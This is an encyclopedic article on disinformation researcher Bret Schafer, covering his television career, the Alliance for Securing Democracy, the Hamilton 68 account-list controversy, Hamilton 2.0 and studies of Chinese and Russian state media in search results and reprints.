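# Bret Schafer's career and work on foreign information manipulation

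## Schafer's career, from television to disinformation research

Bret Schafer is an American analyst who studies how governments, chiefly those of Russia, China and Iran, manipulate what people in other countries read and watch. He is Senior Director of Policy and Research, Information Operations, at ISD-US, the American arm of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that works on extremism and online threats. Before that he spent about eight years at the Alliance for Securing Democracy (the Alliance), a project of the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a think tank in Washington. There he created and managed Hamilton 2.0, a public dashboard of what state media outlets and diplomats publish. Before entering this field, he worked in film and television for more than ten years and then took a master's degree in public diplomacy.

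Almost all the public information about Schafer's first career, in television, comes from short biographies posted by employers and event hosts. People usually supply these biographies themselves, so they are better evidence of how Schafer describes his past than of what happened. They do not conflict on any important point, but some include details that others omit.

### Film, television and Moscow

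The fullest version of Schafer's biography dates from 2016, when the University of Southern California (USC) gave him a student prize. According to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Winner of 2016 Best Student Paper Prize Announced*, he earned a bachelor of science degree in radio, television and film at Northwestern University, with a minor in sociological studies. His current staff biography, ISD's *Bret Schafer*, lists a BS in communications with a major in radio, television and film, which is probably the same degree under a fuller name.

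His jobs in the industry included development assistant at Cartoon Network and development producer at Citizen Skull Productions. Development is the stage at which a studio picks and shapes ideas before filming. He also wrote freelance for Warner Brothers, and at least some of that writing was advertising. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy credited him with work on the "Fear Itself" campaign for the film *Gravity*. The campaign won a 2014 Golden Trailer, a film marketing award, for best TV thriller spot. The Center gave no years for the jobs, and neither GMF nor ISD mentions the award in its biography of him.

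Outside the industry, he worked in Budapest as a radio host and stand-up comedian and played semi-professional baseball in Berlin in Germany's Bundesliga. His later German Marshall Fund biography includes the radio work and baseball but not the comedy, and his ISD biography omits all three.

By 2016 Schafer was in the second year of USC's master's programme in public diplomacy, a government's efforts to inform and influence the public in other countries. He had just finished an internship in the public affairs section of the US embassy in Moscow. Election SOS's *Bret Schafer*, an undated profile from his later years as a fellow at the Alliance, also mentions the internship, but GMF and ISD leave it out.

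The USC Center on Public Diplomacy also called him editor-in-chief of *Public Diplomacy Magazine*, a twice-yearly journal edited by the programme's students. *Crisis Diplomacy*, the magazine's summer 2016 issue, lists him as incoming editor, under Sarah Valeria Salceda. For that issue he interviewed Jon Rubin and Dawn Weleski about Conflict Kitchen, their restaurant serving food from countries in conflict with the United States, and he and four other editors interviewed Carrie Hessler-Radelet of the Peace Corps. The next issue was about adversarial states. The Center introduced it in *Adversarial States Explored in Latest PD Magazine*, arguing that governments with few or no formal relations may have even more need to speak to each other's publics.

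### The prize paper on NATO

In his paper *Ally or Adversary?*, Schafer asked why so few Russians liked NATO. In a 2015 Pew Research Center poll, only 12 per cent of Russians had a favourable view of the alliance, and 50 per cent had a very unfavourable one. Schafer wanted to know whether this dislike was left over from the Cold War, whether it followed Russian opinion of the United States or the European Union, whether Russian media coverage matched it, and whether NATO's public diplomacy had helped.

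He cited older polls to reject the Cold War explanation. In 1997, 43 per cent of Russian respondents did not know that NATO planned to expand eastward. Hostility among ordinary Russians grew later, around the time of NATO's intervention in the Balkans, and Schafer saw it as a reaction to what NATO had done since the Soviet collapse.

For the comparison with the United States and the EU he used Pew's surveys from 2007 to 2015. Russians liked NATO less than its members in every survey, so he compared changes between surveys and not the levels themselves. Pew had skipped the NATO question in 2008 and 2014, which left six changes to work with. He then computed the correlation coefficient

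r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

where x is the change in opinion of the United States (or the EU) over one interval and y the change in opinion of NATO, each measured from its average. A value of 1 means that the two move in perfect step, 0 that they have no linear relation. For favourable views, r came to 0.80 for the United States and 0.52 for the EU. Schafer took 0.73 as the threshold for statistical significance, so the American figure passed and the European one did not.

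Schafer acknowledged that six data points are very few, and the result is more fragile than the 0.80 suggests. The 0.73 threshold is for a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level; a two-sided test would require 0.81. Nearly all of the correlation comes from 2009–2010, when opinion of both the United States and NATO rose sharply, and 2013–2015, when both fell sharply because of the Ukraine crisis. Across the other four intervals, the same formula gives about −0.1, or no relation. For very unfavourable views, the correlations for the United States and the EU were almost equal, at 0.95 and 0.94. Schafer thought the hostility after 2013 was aimed at the West in general, not at NATO in particular.

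His best evidence comes from between 2009 and 2010, when favourable Russian views of the United States rose by 13 points and of NATO by 16, while those of the EU stayed at 69 per cent. NATO had just admitted Albania and Croatia, so its rating should have fallen if Russians objected to expansion. Schafer attributed the gains to better relations between presidents Obama and Medvedev, including a nuclear arms treaty and the shelving of an American missile shield in Central Europe, though he called this speculation.

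He also rated twenty videos about NATO from the YouTube channel of RT, the Russian state's English-language broadcaster. All ten from 2013–2015 were negative. Of the ten from 2009–2010, six were negative and four neutral. He called the sample too small to be significant. Because RT broadcasts in English, the videos are also weak evidence of the coverage that Russians saw at home.

Schafer could not answer the project's original question, about NATO's public diplomacy, because the polls were too irregular. He nevertheless criticised NATO for trying to rebut Russian claims one by one, above all for flatly denying that it had ever promised not to expand eastward. He argued that Russians had believed in that promise for a quarter of a century and that contradicting them was likely to provoke an adverse reaction. He wanted NATO to listen more and to look for common ground, such as counterterrorism.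 He admitted that he had no hard data for this part, but the abstract states without that reservation that NATO's approach was ineffective and "largely counter-productive".

### The Alliance for Securing Democracy

Within about a year and a half of the prize, Schafer was working for an organisation set up to expose Russian propaganda. This was consistent with the paper, which criticised messages meant for Russians but allowed that rebuttals might rally audiences in NATO countries, the people the Alliance wanted to reach.

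The German Marshall Fund (GMF) launched the Alliance in July 2017 because of Russia's interference in the 2016 American election. GMF's *The Game Has Changed* called that election the first in which US intelligence agencies had expressed "high confidence" that Russia interfered on President Putin's orders. In *'Alliance for Securing Democracy' Launches at GMF*, the founders focused more on future elections than on 2016, pointing to coming votes in Germany and Italy and to the 2018 midterms. They promised to document Russian operations publicly and to develop defences that democracies could share. According to Democracy Digest's *Alliance for Securing Democracy will counter information warfare*, Josh Rogin of the *Washington Post* described the plan as a repository of information about Russian political influence in the United States and Europe.

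Two people from opposite parties ran it. Laura Rosenberger, the director, had been a foreign policy adviser to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and Jamie Fly had been counsellor for foreign and national security affairs to the Republican senator Marco Rubio. Their similarly mixed advisory council included Michael Chertoff, secretary of homeland security under George W. Bush; Michael McFaul, Obama's ambassador to Moscow; and Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia.

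In Schafer's field, information manipulation means deliberate attempts to mislead an audience through false content, hidden sources or artificial amplification, so even a true story can be part of it if fake accounts are pushing it. Computational propaganda is the use of automation, algorithms and social media data to spread political messages. Public diplomacy specialists had begun to worry about it by the time the Alliance opened. Powers and Kounalakis (2017) edited *Can Public Diplomacy Survive the Internet*, a volume on bots, echo chambers and disinformation, for the commission that appraises American public diplomacy. Markos Kounalakis also sat on the advisory board of the magazine that Schafer had edited. During the 2017–2018 Congress, the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a US government body, held a briefing on computational propaganda, where the speakers included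 Karen Kornbluh of GMF.

Analysts also distinguish overt operations, such as an RT broadcast or an ambassador's Twitter post, from covert ones, which hide the link to the state. Schafer wrote about a covert case for the National Urban League, an American civil rights organisation, in its *State of Black America 2019*. Employees of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, had posed online as Black activists. According to a summary by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, he argued that anonymity and the sorting of users into separate audiences had made the impersonation possible. The Alliance's two Hamilton dashboards also differ in how open their sources are. The first, Hamilton 68, followed about 600 Twitter accounts that the Alliance did not disclose, while Hamilton 2.0 follows named official sources.

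### Titles and colleagues

Schafer's exact starting date at the Alliance for Securing Democracy is unclear. The earliest item in *Bret Schafer*, the list of his work on the Alliance's website, is dated 3 November 2017. The Alliance called him a social media analyst in August 2018 and "Social Media Analyst and Communications Officer" that November. The National Urban League also used the double title in its undated author note, *Bret Schafer*. The Alliance called him only a social media analyst in items from March and May 2019, so the shorter title may be shorthand.

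Schafer was promoted to fellow between 13 May and 16 September 2019. An Alliance for Securing Democracy newsletter from the latter date calls him "Media and Disinformation Fellow". Hamilton 2.0 had gone online earlier that month. By December, the alliance's *Securing Democracy Dispatch* gave his title as "Fellow for Media and Digital Disinformation". He still held that title on 11 May 2021, when he presented a dashboard on the German election for the alliance. He had been promoted again by 7 December 2022, when the alliance's *Bret Schafer Joins Background Briefing* (2022) described him as a senior fellow and head of the information manipulation team. GMF's page listed him as senior fellow for media and digital disinformation but did not mention the team.

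The leadership changed while Schafer was there. Zack Cooper, an Asia specialist who had served in the Pentagon and White House under George W. Bush, became co-director when Fly left to run Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, as the German Marshall Fund announced in *Zack Cooper Joins GMF as Co-Director of the Alliance for Securing Democracy*. Rosenberger left for the Biden White House in 2021, and Laura Thornton became director that May. David Salvo was managing director at the end.

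Two of Schafer's senior colleagues later became co-authors. Rachael Dean Wilson was head of external affairs when the Alliance for Securing Democracy launched Hamilton 2.0, and Jessica Brandt was head of policy and research by the end of 2019. In 2023 they and Schafer published a strategy for American public diplomacy, the subject of Schafer's degree. Brandt later directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center and was a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations by September 2026, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The researchers Peter Benzoni and Krystyna Sikora worked with Schafer on Russian state media in Latin America in 2025. Joseph Bodnar, another co-author, speaks for ISD on Russian operations, for instance in ISD's *Russian influence operation hijacks Bluesky accounts to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda*.

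### The merger into ISD-US

On 4 December 2025, ISD (2025) announced that the Alliance would merge into ISD-US on 1 January 2026. Sasha Havlicek, ISD's chief executive, said that pooling the two groups' skills was urgent when "the sector has been significantly weakened". Salvo called the merger a "force multiplier" for research, policy work and dealings with civil society. These reasons come from the merging parties, who gave no figures for money or staff. Together, the two groups had already built a tool to map Russian propaganda networks, analysed pro-Beijing campaigns and tracked how RT got around European restrictions. In the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *ASD and ISD-US Announce Merger*, Salvo told supporters that the Alliance was ending "as a formal initiative".

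The German Marshall Fund now lists Schafer as a former senior fellow. ISD gives his new title and areas of expertise but does not list his duties. His expertise is much the same as it was at the Alliance: computational propaganda, state-backed information operations and technology policy. ISD's remit is wider and also covers terrorism, violent extremism and hate. With the merger, it plans to offer policy support and training to American state and local bodies alongside its monitoring of Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations.

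## The first Hamilton dashboard and the dispute over its account list

Hamilton 68 was a public website that showed, in near real time, what roughly 600 Twitter accounts were posting. The Alliance for Securing Democracy opened it on 2 August 2017 and named it after the Federalist Paper in which Alexander Hamilton wrote about protecting American elections from foreign meddling. In its launch post, the Alliance said it wanted to help journalists and ordinary readers recognise Russian messages and spot disinformation campaigns as soon as they began.

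Schafer explained the dashboard to reporters but is not named as one of its designers. In a note to *A View from the Digital Trenches*, his report on the dashboard's first year, Schafer (2018) described it as a collaboration between the Alliance and four outside researchers: Clint Watts, a former FBI agent; J.M. Berger, a specialist in extremist propaganda; Andrew Weisburd; and Jonathon Morgan. Berger wrote the methodology, which relied on techniques he and Morgan had used to map Islamic State supporters on Twitter.

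### How the designers chose the accounts

The designers started from three networks, each with thousands of accounts. According to the methodology that the Alliance for Securing Democracy published in August 2017, they found the first by tracking disinformation that spread in step with the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. They looked at who was promoting it and dropped people who had merely come across a story and shared it. For the second, they took users who openly called themselves pro-Russian and searched their followers for a connected group that tweeted the same themes. The third consisted of accounts that seemed to use automation to boost others.

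To find that automated network, Berger looked for accounts that got far more interaction than their size would predict. One had 5,000 followers but ranked among the top ten influencers, alongside accounts with millions. He suspected that bots were retweeting these accounts, and he was right. Many of the accounts also looked like bots, and some tweeted hundreds of times a day.

The team then scored the accounts in each network:

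- Influence measured how many interactions an account drew from others in the network, weighted by the type of interaction and by follower numbers.
- Exposure measured how many interactions the account directed at others, with the same weighting.
- Engagement was the sum of influence and exposure.
- In-groupness compared an account's ties inside the network with its ties outside. A high score meant that the account closely resembled the ones the team had started from.

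Calculating in-groupness in full took weeks or months, so Morgan and Berger trained a machine learning model on earlier scores to estimate it faster. The team combined samples from the three networks into one list of 600 accounts.

These scores measure how close an account is to other accounts, not whether it belongs to the Russian government, and the Alliance acknowledged this from the start. It said the list included accounts that Russia probably controlled, "patriotic" pro-Russian users with loose or no ties to the government, and people whom those two groups had influenced and who might not know they were part of a network. It did not say how many of the 600 accounts were in each group.

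Visitors to the site saw only totals. The dashboard counted hashtags, topics (other words in the tweets) and links, and ranked each by number of uses over the past 48 hours and by percentage increase over the same period. A separate panel displayed tweets from official Russian outlets.

### #ReleaseTheMemo

The dashboard's best-known case began on 18 January 2018. Republican staff on the House Intelligence Committee had written a short classified memo about the surveillance of Trump's associates, and the committee voted to let other members of Congress read it. Conservatives on Twitter used the hashtag #ReleaseTheMemo to call for its publication.

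The next day Schafer told the Associated Press that he had "never seen any single hashtag" with so much activity behind it, but added, "My guess is this started organically." *Correction*, the reissued version of the story by LoBianco and O'Brien, reported that WikiLeaks and Donald Trump Jr. had promoted the hashtag early. Schafer thought the Russian-linked accounts might simply have "hopped on it".

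Press reports were less careful with the figures. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that use of the hashtag among the 600 accounts had risen by 315,500 per cent in about a day. An increase from one use to 3,156 would give exactly that percentage, so it mostly shows that the hashtag was new. Mother Jones gave a more useful number, about 3,700 uses in 48 hours, or roughly six per account.

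That was still a lot for this network. On 24 September 2017, when the accounts were tweeting heavily about the protests by American football players during the national anthem, their most popular hashtag had only 106 uses. But their total output was not unusual. According to Schafer's year-end figures, they sent 26,144 tweets on 19 January, fewer than the 28,103 they sent on 1 November, the day after a terror attack in New York. So Schafer was right that the accounts had concentrated on one hashtag to an unusual degree. But the dashboard counted only the accounts it tracked, so it could not show how much of the hashtag's traffic across Twitter came from them.

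The Alliance had said that its list included real people, but politicians and commentators often left this out. Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Adam Schiff cited the Alliance's data in a letter to Twitter's chief executive. Five months after the Alliance's statement, Jeremy Bash told MSNBC viewers that the data covered "Russian-linked bots, automatic accounts, fake accounts", according to a collection of broadcast quotations by The Informer Post.

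Twitter's staff disagreed with the story internally. In emails published in the Twitter Files, a series of reports on the company's internal documents, Yoel Roth of its trust and safety division wrote that he had checked the accounts behind the first 50 tweets with the hashtag and that none showed any sign of affiliation with Russia.

In a 2023 fact sheet, the Alliance for Securing Democracy responded with data that Twitter had released about a year after the campaign. The data included more than 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts that Twitter had tied to foreign information operations, including Russia's Internet Research Agency. The Alliance added that it had believed at the time that Russian-linked accounts "likely represented a very, very small percentage of the overall engagement".

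Roth's finding and the Alliance's are compatible. His 50 tweets are evidence about who started the hashtag, and Schafer had guessed the same. The 5,000 mentions are good evidence that foreign operators joined in, so it is wrong to say there was no foreign involvement. But they do not show that the dashboard's list was accurate, because the Alliance did not say whether any of the accounts behind those mentions were among the 600 on the list.

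### Schafer's explanations in 2018

Schafer had made similar remarks before the memo. In an article reposted by the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2018), he said of December's attacks on Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference, "I don't think we've ever seen as much concentrated activity on that topic." The dashboard was then about five months old, so his comparison covered only a short period. In Mother Jones' *Sean Hannity Is Now a Favorite Weapon of Online Trolls Attacking America* (2018), he said that the Fox News host's website had become one of the domains the accounts shared most.

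As the year went on, Schafer and the Alliance for Securing Democracy spent more time explaining what the data could not show. In an early 2018 clarification, the Alliance wrote that the dashboard did not "track bots", and that a hashtag could appear on it without having started in the network or needing the network's help. The Alliance also warned against treating the accounts as a representative sample of Russian-linked accounts online, although at launch it had said that it combined the three samples "with an eye toward providing a representative snapshot" of Russia's English-language operations. The warning is more defensible than the launch statement, which readers in 2017 had reason to believe.

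In April 2018 Schafer himself criticised news coverage that used the dashboard to report that Russian bots were supporting the Fox News host Laura Ingraham. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that many partisan topics on the dashboard were "merely used to gain a following" for messages about foreign policy. He said #Syria was by far the accounts' most-used hashtag since the project began, and that articles about a single trending topic rarely mentioned this.

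His report that November gave the evidence for this view. In tweets about Trump or American football, the accounts linked mostly to American sites, especially right-leaning ones. In tweets about Ukraine and Syria, they linked most often to RT, followed by pro-Kremlin sites such as Stalker Zone, a little-visited blog that Schafer attributed to a Ukrainian separatist. A list of only ordinary American conservatives seems unlikely to produce that pattern.

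But the totals do not show whether the same accounts did both. A list that combined committed pro-Kremlin users with Trump supporters who had no interest in Syria would produce similar totals. Schafer wrote that most accounts mixed their messages, but his detailed example, @wokeluisa, was a known Internet Research Agency account that posed as a Black activist and was not identified from the Hamilton list.

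Schafer also compared the dashboard with tweets from known Internet Research Agency accounts, which researchers at Clemson University had collected. The collection held 1,140 tweets from 27 English-language accounts for 24 September 2017, and more than 60 per cent of them concerned the football protests, also a leading topic on the dashboard. The next day, the top link in the monitored accounts' #TakeTheKnee tweets was an article about players' violence against women, and 23 of the known agency accounts posted the same article. The shared article is better evidence than the shared topic, because many Americans were discussing the protests, but it shows only that the two groups used similar material, not that the same people ran them. Schafer could not extend the comparison far beyond December 2017 because Twitter was suspending the agency's accounts.

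He also called "Russian-linked" an "imperfect description", because accounts that regularly promote Russian narratives may have no links to Russia. He wrote that Hamilton data alone could not show whether the accounts were driving a conversation or following it.

### The undisclosed list

Critics objected to the secrecy within days of the launch. Meduza (2017), an independent Russian news site, argued that the lack of clarity was already producing misleading coverage. The German Marshall Fund had told Meduza that it did not want to be dragged into "hundreds of individual debates over which troll fits which role". During the memo affair, Julian Assange of WikiLeaks called the methodology "unfalsifiable".

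The Alliance withheld the list because it said operators would change their behaviour or abandon their accounts once exposed, making the dashboard useless. It also thought it unethical to name people who might not know their role in the network, and it was unwilling to accuse even one person wrongly. The ethical argument is strong, since a published list would probably have brought harassment, but it does not resolve Assange's complaint, because nobody outside the Alliance could check whether the accounts belonged on the list. The Alliance could have let a few independent researchers examine it in confidence.

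The Alliance replied that it had tried to correct the press's misuse of the data by repeatedly publishing clarifications and challenging false reports, including those about Ingraham. Watts himself had doubts by early 2018. According to FPRI's *Fox Fellow Clint Watts Quoted in the Nation* (2018), he told BuzzFeed that he was no longer "convinced on this bot thing" and that the story was "overdone".

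The Alliance was partly responsible for the confusion. Racket News' *Hamilton 68* pointed out that the original page displayed the network's output under the heading "Content Tweeted by Bots and Trolls". Reporters who called the accounts Russian bots were following that heading and ignoring the methodology. In May 2023 the *Washington Post* corrected seven articles and a newsletter. Fox News' *Matt Taibbi threatened with prison time for 'contradicting' testimony, Democrat claims* reproduced the *Post*'s note, which said the articles had "incorrectly implied" that the Russian government or its agents controlled the accounts.

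### The Twitter Files

Those corrections followed a 27 January 2023 report by the journalist Matt Taibbi, who had obtained internal Twitter emails. In *Move Over, Jayson Blair*, published by Racket News, he called Hamilton 68 a "scam" and said it had passed off ordinary American conversations as Russian scheming.

The emails show that Twitter had identified the accounts on the list in 2017. The dashboard got its data from Twitter, so staff could see which accounts it was tracking. InfluenceWatch quotes Roth as calling the selection "bizarre, and seemingly quite arbitrary", and he thought it was weighted strongly towards pro-Trump accounts. In October 2017 he wrote that Twitter should call the project out as "bullshit". In January 2018 he wrote that the project falsely accused "legitimate right-leaning accounts of being Russian bots".

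He also proposed telling the Alliance that if it didn't publish the list, Twitter would. Colleagues were reluctant, according to Twitter Files' *MOVE OVER, JAYSON BLAIR* (2023). Emily Horne warned against pushing back too hard in public, and Carlos Monje wrote that Twitter had to "play a longer game".

Roth's analysis found 644 accounts, of which 36 had registered in Russia, many of them with ties to RT. Taibbi also stressed that 86 per cent were English-language accounts, but this proves little because the designers had set out to track operations aimed at Americans. A more damaging finding was that between a fifth and a third of the accounts were spammy or nearly dead, had little reach and were not amplifying the real ones, whereas the Alliance had described its automated network as accounts that boosted others.

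Taibbi contacted people on the list. Dave Shestokas, a Chicago lawyer who had written a book about the US Constitution, called his inclusion "incredible". Joe Lauria, editor of the left-leaning site Consortium News, was angry. The Alliance replied that some of the people Taibbi presented as ordinary citizens had contributed to RT or worked for outlets that Russian state media often retweeted, but it would not discuss individuals.

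It also rejected the comparison with a McCarthyite blacklist, saying it had never shared the accounts in a way that could have been used to silence or defame anyone. It answered the charge that the dashboard had been used to smear Tulsi Gabbard's presidential campaign by saying that Hamilton 68 had closed almost two years before the 2020 primaries. The gap was closer to fourteen months, but the dashboard had closed before Gabbard entered the race.

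Taibbi's evidence is limited too because, as he noted, a third party had searched Twitter's documents and might have missed material. According to Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68*, he had asked the Alliance for an explanation before publication and received none. Less than two weeks after Taibbi's report, Roth gave a House committee written testimony about Russian interference and the Twitter Files that did not mention Hamilton 68 (*Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD*, 2023).

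### Two measures of accuracy

In 2017 the Alliance claimed that its list of 600 accounts was at least 98 per cent accurate, by which it meant that an estimated 12 at most were irrelevant to a pro-Russian network. Roth's figure of 36 in 644, about 5.6 per cent, does not contradict this claim, because it counts the accounts that had registered in Russia.

An American in Ohio who retweets RT all day belongs on the list by the Alliance's standard but does not add to Roth's count. That count could also miss Russian operators who registered their accounts abroad. In his testimony, Roth described accounts posing as Americans from Wisconsin and New York that Twitter had traced through phone numbers in St Petersburg, and he said such operators had become better at avoiding detection. The 5.6 per cent figure therefore does not rule out Russian connections among the other accounts, but it makes any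 report that treated the whole list as Russian very hard to defend.

The Alliance based the 98 per cent figure on the performance of its scores and on a manual review, but it published no test in which outsiders judged a sample of the 600 accounts. An account counted as relevant largely because it resembled accounts the designers had already judged relevant. If those judgements were too broad, the scores would have reproduced the mistake.

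The Alliance's descriptions of the manual review are also hard to reconcile. In 2017 it wrote that it had "manually reviewed the final list" to remove noise, but in 2023 it wrote that the team "did not individually review or verify all accounts". Both could be true if the reviewers looked at only some accounts, or if the team added others later, since the fact sheet describes the list as "dynamic" and as having more than 600 accounts. But a reader in 2017 would have taken the first statement to mean that someone had looked at every account.

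Schafer reported that a further manual review in 2018 found several accounts, mainly automated ones, that had been repurposed and no longer mattered to Russian messaging. The team removed them that May. The number of tweets on the month's busiest day fell from 33,139 in April to 16,956 in May, so a small number of bots may have produced much of the traffic that reporters had been quoting.

No independent researcher has published a check of the full list. Roth's analysis comes closest, and he had registration data that the Alliance lacked. But he worked for a company with an interest in playing down Russian activity on its platform, and the public has seen only the parts of his analysis that Taibbi released.

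### Closure

The Alliance shut down Hamilton 68 in December 2018, four years before the Twitter Files. In the 2023 fact sheet, it gave three reasons: its conversations with Twitter, Twitter's release of data on the Internet Research Agency, and its decision to focus on overt messaging. It described the talks with Roth's team as "very frank and ultimately constructive" and said both sides were frustrated by how people misread the data.

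In October 2018, Twitter released a public archive of more than 3,800 accounts that it attributed to the agency, which weakened the case for an undisclosed list of suspected accounts. The Alliance said its talks with Twitter also influenced the design of the successor, Hamilton 2.0, which follows only accounts the Alliance can name.

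## Hamilton 2.0 and studies of how state media content spreads

When Hamilton 2.0 launched in September 2019, it collected posts from more than 140 Twitter accounts of Russian diplomats and media outlets, articles from four state-sponsored news websites, RT's television news, and videos from the RT America and RT UK YouTube channels, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy.

The Alliance calls Schafer the dashboard's creator and manager, but the data firm Atlas Public Policy also says, in *Hamilton 2.0 Dashboard* (2023), that it "created" the dashboard. Atlas manages the data collection and, with its partner Debunk.eu, combines the material in a single database that it updates several times a day. Presumably Schafer conceived and ran the project while Atlas wrote the software.

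### What users can look up

The dashboard ranks the most active accounts, the most popular tweets and hashtags, the most mentioned topics and countries, and the articles most shared on Facebook. A companion search engine, Social Data Search, finds individual posts and translates tweets into English. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, users can search for a phrase, exclude words or look for words that occur close together. The query "COVID19 Vaccine"~5, for example, finds posts with no more than five words between the two terms.

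Schafer wanted people to study long-term patterns instead of the most divisive story of the day. At the launch, he gave the example of Russian diplomats and state media taking Beijing's side on the Hong Kong protests, the trade war and the telecoms company Huawei. He said the data gave "clear evidence" of a strategic decision to act as China's "cheerleader in the West". The data are good evidence of what these sources published, but they cannot show that anyone in Moscow made such a decision.

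Another launch finding lacked a comparison with other outlets. RT America and RT UK had posted two YouTube segments about a nuclear accident near Arkhangelsk, in northern Russia, and more than 40 about Jeffrey Epstein, the American sex offender. The Alliance for Securing Democracy concluded that Russia would rather spread negative stories about the West than positive ones about itself. But Epstein had died in jail that August, and Western channels might well have covered him far more than the accident too. The Alliance later added a small set of global media accounts for comparison.

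Hamilton 2.0 also added Chinese and Iranian sources. By autumn 2023, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Key Findings from the New Hamilton 2.0 Dashboard*, it was tracking more than 1,300 accounts, channels and pages, mostly aimed at foreign audiences. A related tool, the German Election Dashboard, tracked what influential foreign sources published before the 2021 federal election. Social Data Search also covers that dashboard's posts.

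### What naming the sources solved

Hamilton 2.0 largely resolves Assange's complaint about the first dashboard. The Alliance publishes the accounts it tracks, so readers can check whether an embassy's account belongs there. It no longer needs to score how closely a stranger's tweets resemble Russian ones.

Readers can still misuse the data, because official accounts often repost people who have no connection to any government. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, which describes the dashboard as providing "the questions, not the answers", warns that it would be "INCORRECT" to connect such people to state propaganda without further evidence.

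Because of this openness, Hamilton 2.0 cannot capture covert operations. A fake American account run by an Internet Research Agency employee would appear in it only if an official account reposted its content.

It also cannot measure persuasion. In the month to 24 October 2023, the Telegram channel of RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, received more than a billion views. But the channel is in Russian, so many of those views probably came from inside Russia and are weak evidence of the agency's influence abroad.

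Schafer's ISD-US colleagues Sikora and Bodnar (2026) tracked about 150 official Iranian accounts on X in *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war*. They compared the 50 days before the Iran war began in February with the 50 days after. Posts rose from about 10,500 to 40,000 and likes from 660,000 to 22 million, or from roughly 63 likes per post to 550. The accounts had switched to jokes and AI-generated videos mocking President Trump, which Sikora and Bodnar argued had helped recast Iran as a witty underdog. The audience grew, but they had no opinion data, and people can laugh at an embassy's joke without thinking better of its government.

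### Losing the platforms' data

On 13 July 2023, X (formerly Twitter) cut off the Alliance's access to its API, which outside software uses to collect posts. Most of Hamilton 2.0's several million data points had come from Twitter. X had ended free access for researchers, and NOTUS's *Political Disinformation Is Getting Harder to Track on Social Media* put the price of large-scale access at $42,000 a month.

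The Alliance rebuilt the dashboard around Telegram, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and state websites. The new version made differences between Russia, Iran and China easier to see. Russia did best on Telegram. Iran's most popular posts were on Instagram, where Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, had the ten most liked and commented-on posts in a month. The ten largest Chinese state media pages on Facebook had more than half a billion followers combined. Their top posts were about subjects such as food and festivals, and were much softer than Chinese diplomats' posts on X.

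Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, closed its research tool CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, so the Alliance could no longer use it to collect new posts from either platform. From 1 April 2025, the Alliance displayed only the past 30 days of data because of rising costs. Users could search two years of data and had to ask for anything older. The dashboard later had tabs for X and TikTok, which suggests that the Alliance had found another source of X data, although its search page still described the X posts as an archive.

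It is unclear whether the dashboard survived the merger. In July 2026, ISD (2026) relaunched another of the Alliance's tools as the Authoritarian Interference Tracker, a catalogue of more than 290 Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations since 2022. ISD did not mention Hamilton 2.0 in that announcement or in its merger announcement.

### Chinese state media in search results

Schafer and his colleagues also used Hamilton 2.0's list of outlets to study how often people come across state media without looking for it, which the dashboard does not cover. For *Winning the Web* (Brandt, Schafer and colleagues, 2022), they searched for 12 terms on Google, Google News, Bing, Bing News and YouTube every day from 1 November 2021 to 28 February 2022 and recorded the first page of results. Seven terms concerned Xinjiang, the region where China has interned Uyghurs on a mass scale, and five concerned the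 origins of COVID-19.

Of 70,042 results, 11,191 (16 per cent) came from Chinese state media. The share was 25 per cent on YouTube, 22 per cent in news searches and 6 per cent in ordinary web searches.

Chinese state media appeared almost every day in searches for "Xinjiang debunked", a phrase Chinese accounts promote, and in searches for the neutral term "Xinjiang". For "Xinjiang", at least one state outlet was among the top results on 106 of the 120 days in news searches and on 118 days on YouTube. "Uyghur", also a neutral term, returned only ten state media items in news searches over the whole period.

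Brandt and colleagues suggested two reasons. The first is that news searches favour fresh articles, and Chinese outlets keep publishing new ones about old subjects. For "Unit 731", a Japanese biological weapons unit of the Second World War that Beijing has worked into its COVID-19 theories, state media appeared in news results every day but never in web results. The second reason is data voids, which are search terms that reliable sources have published almost nothing about. For example, web searches returned poor results for "EVALI virologist", a phrase from a Chinese theory linking the pandemic to an American outbreak of vaping injuries.

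Schafer gave the first explanation more bluntly in The Wall Street Journal's *China Excels in Google Rankings on Xinjiang and Covid-19 Searches*: "Western media and think tanks aren't producing content every day about Xinjiang." Chinese state media were publishing about it daily. If he is right, Beijing may not need to manipulate search engines to rank well in their results.

The 16 per cent figure applies only to these 12 terms, which the team chose because they matter to Beijing. The team also counted the same page again each day it appeared. A high rank does not guarantee a large audience. One video suggesting that the coronavirus came from Fort Detrick, an American military laboratory, topped YouTube's results for that term 78 times but had fewer than 27,000 views. The study tracked search results and did not measure how many people searched for the terms or what they came to believe.

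### From search results to information laundering

The team also compared headlines and identified 19 outlets in 16 countries that had reprinted Chinese state media stories. Counting these reprints would have raised the state media total by nearly 10 per cent. The *Helsinki Times*, an English-language Finnish site with a section for articles from *China Daily*, appeared in web results for "Xinjiang debunked" on 119 of 120 days. Some of the reprints come from formal agreements. Xinhua, China's state news agency, has deals with MSN and the Italian agency ANSA, among others.

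Researchers use the term "information laundering" for republishing state media content through other sites so that readers no longer see where it came from. As with money laundering, each transfer makes the origin harder to trace. *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll* (Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues, 2024) cites a Soviet precedent in which the KGB used an Indian newspaper to claim that the AIDS virus came from an American government laboratory. The story eventually reached the CBS Evening News.

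They admitted the term fits some reprints badly. RT does not hide that it is Russian, and a site that openly credits RT could say it is doing what thousands of newspapers do with Associated Press stories. They kept the term because many readers would still miss the source and because RT benefits when people see its message without its brand. The first reason is stronger for sites that hide or bury the credit than for those that display it.

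### How the Information Laundromat finds copies

The Alliance, ISD and the University of Amsterdam built the Information Laundromat, an open-source tool for finding such copies. It is probably the joint mapping tool that ISD mentioned in its merger announcement.

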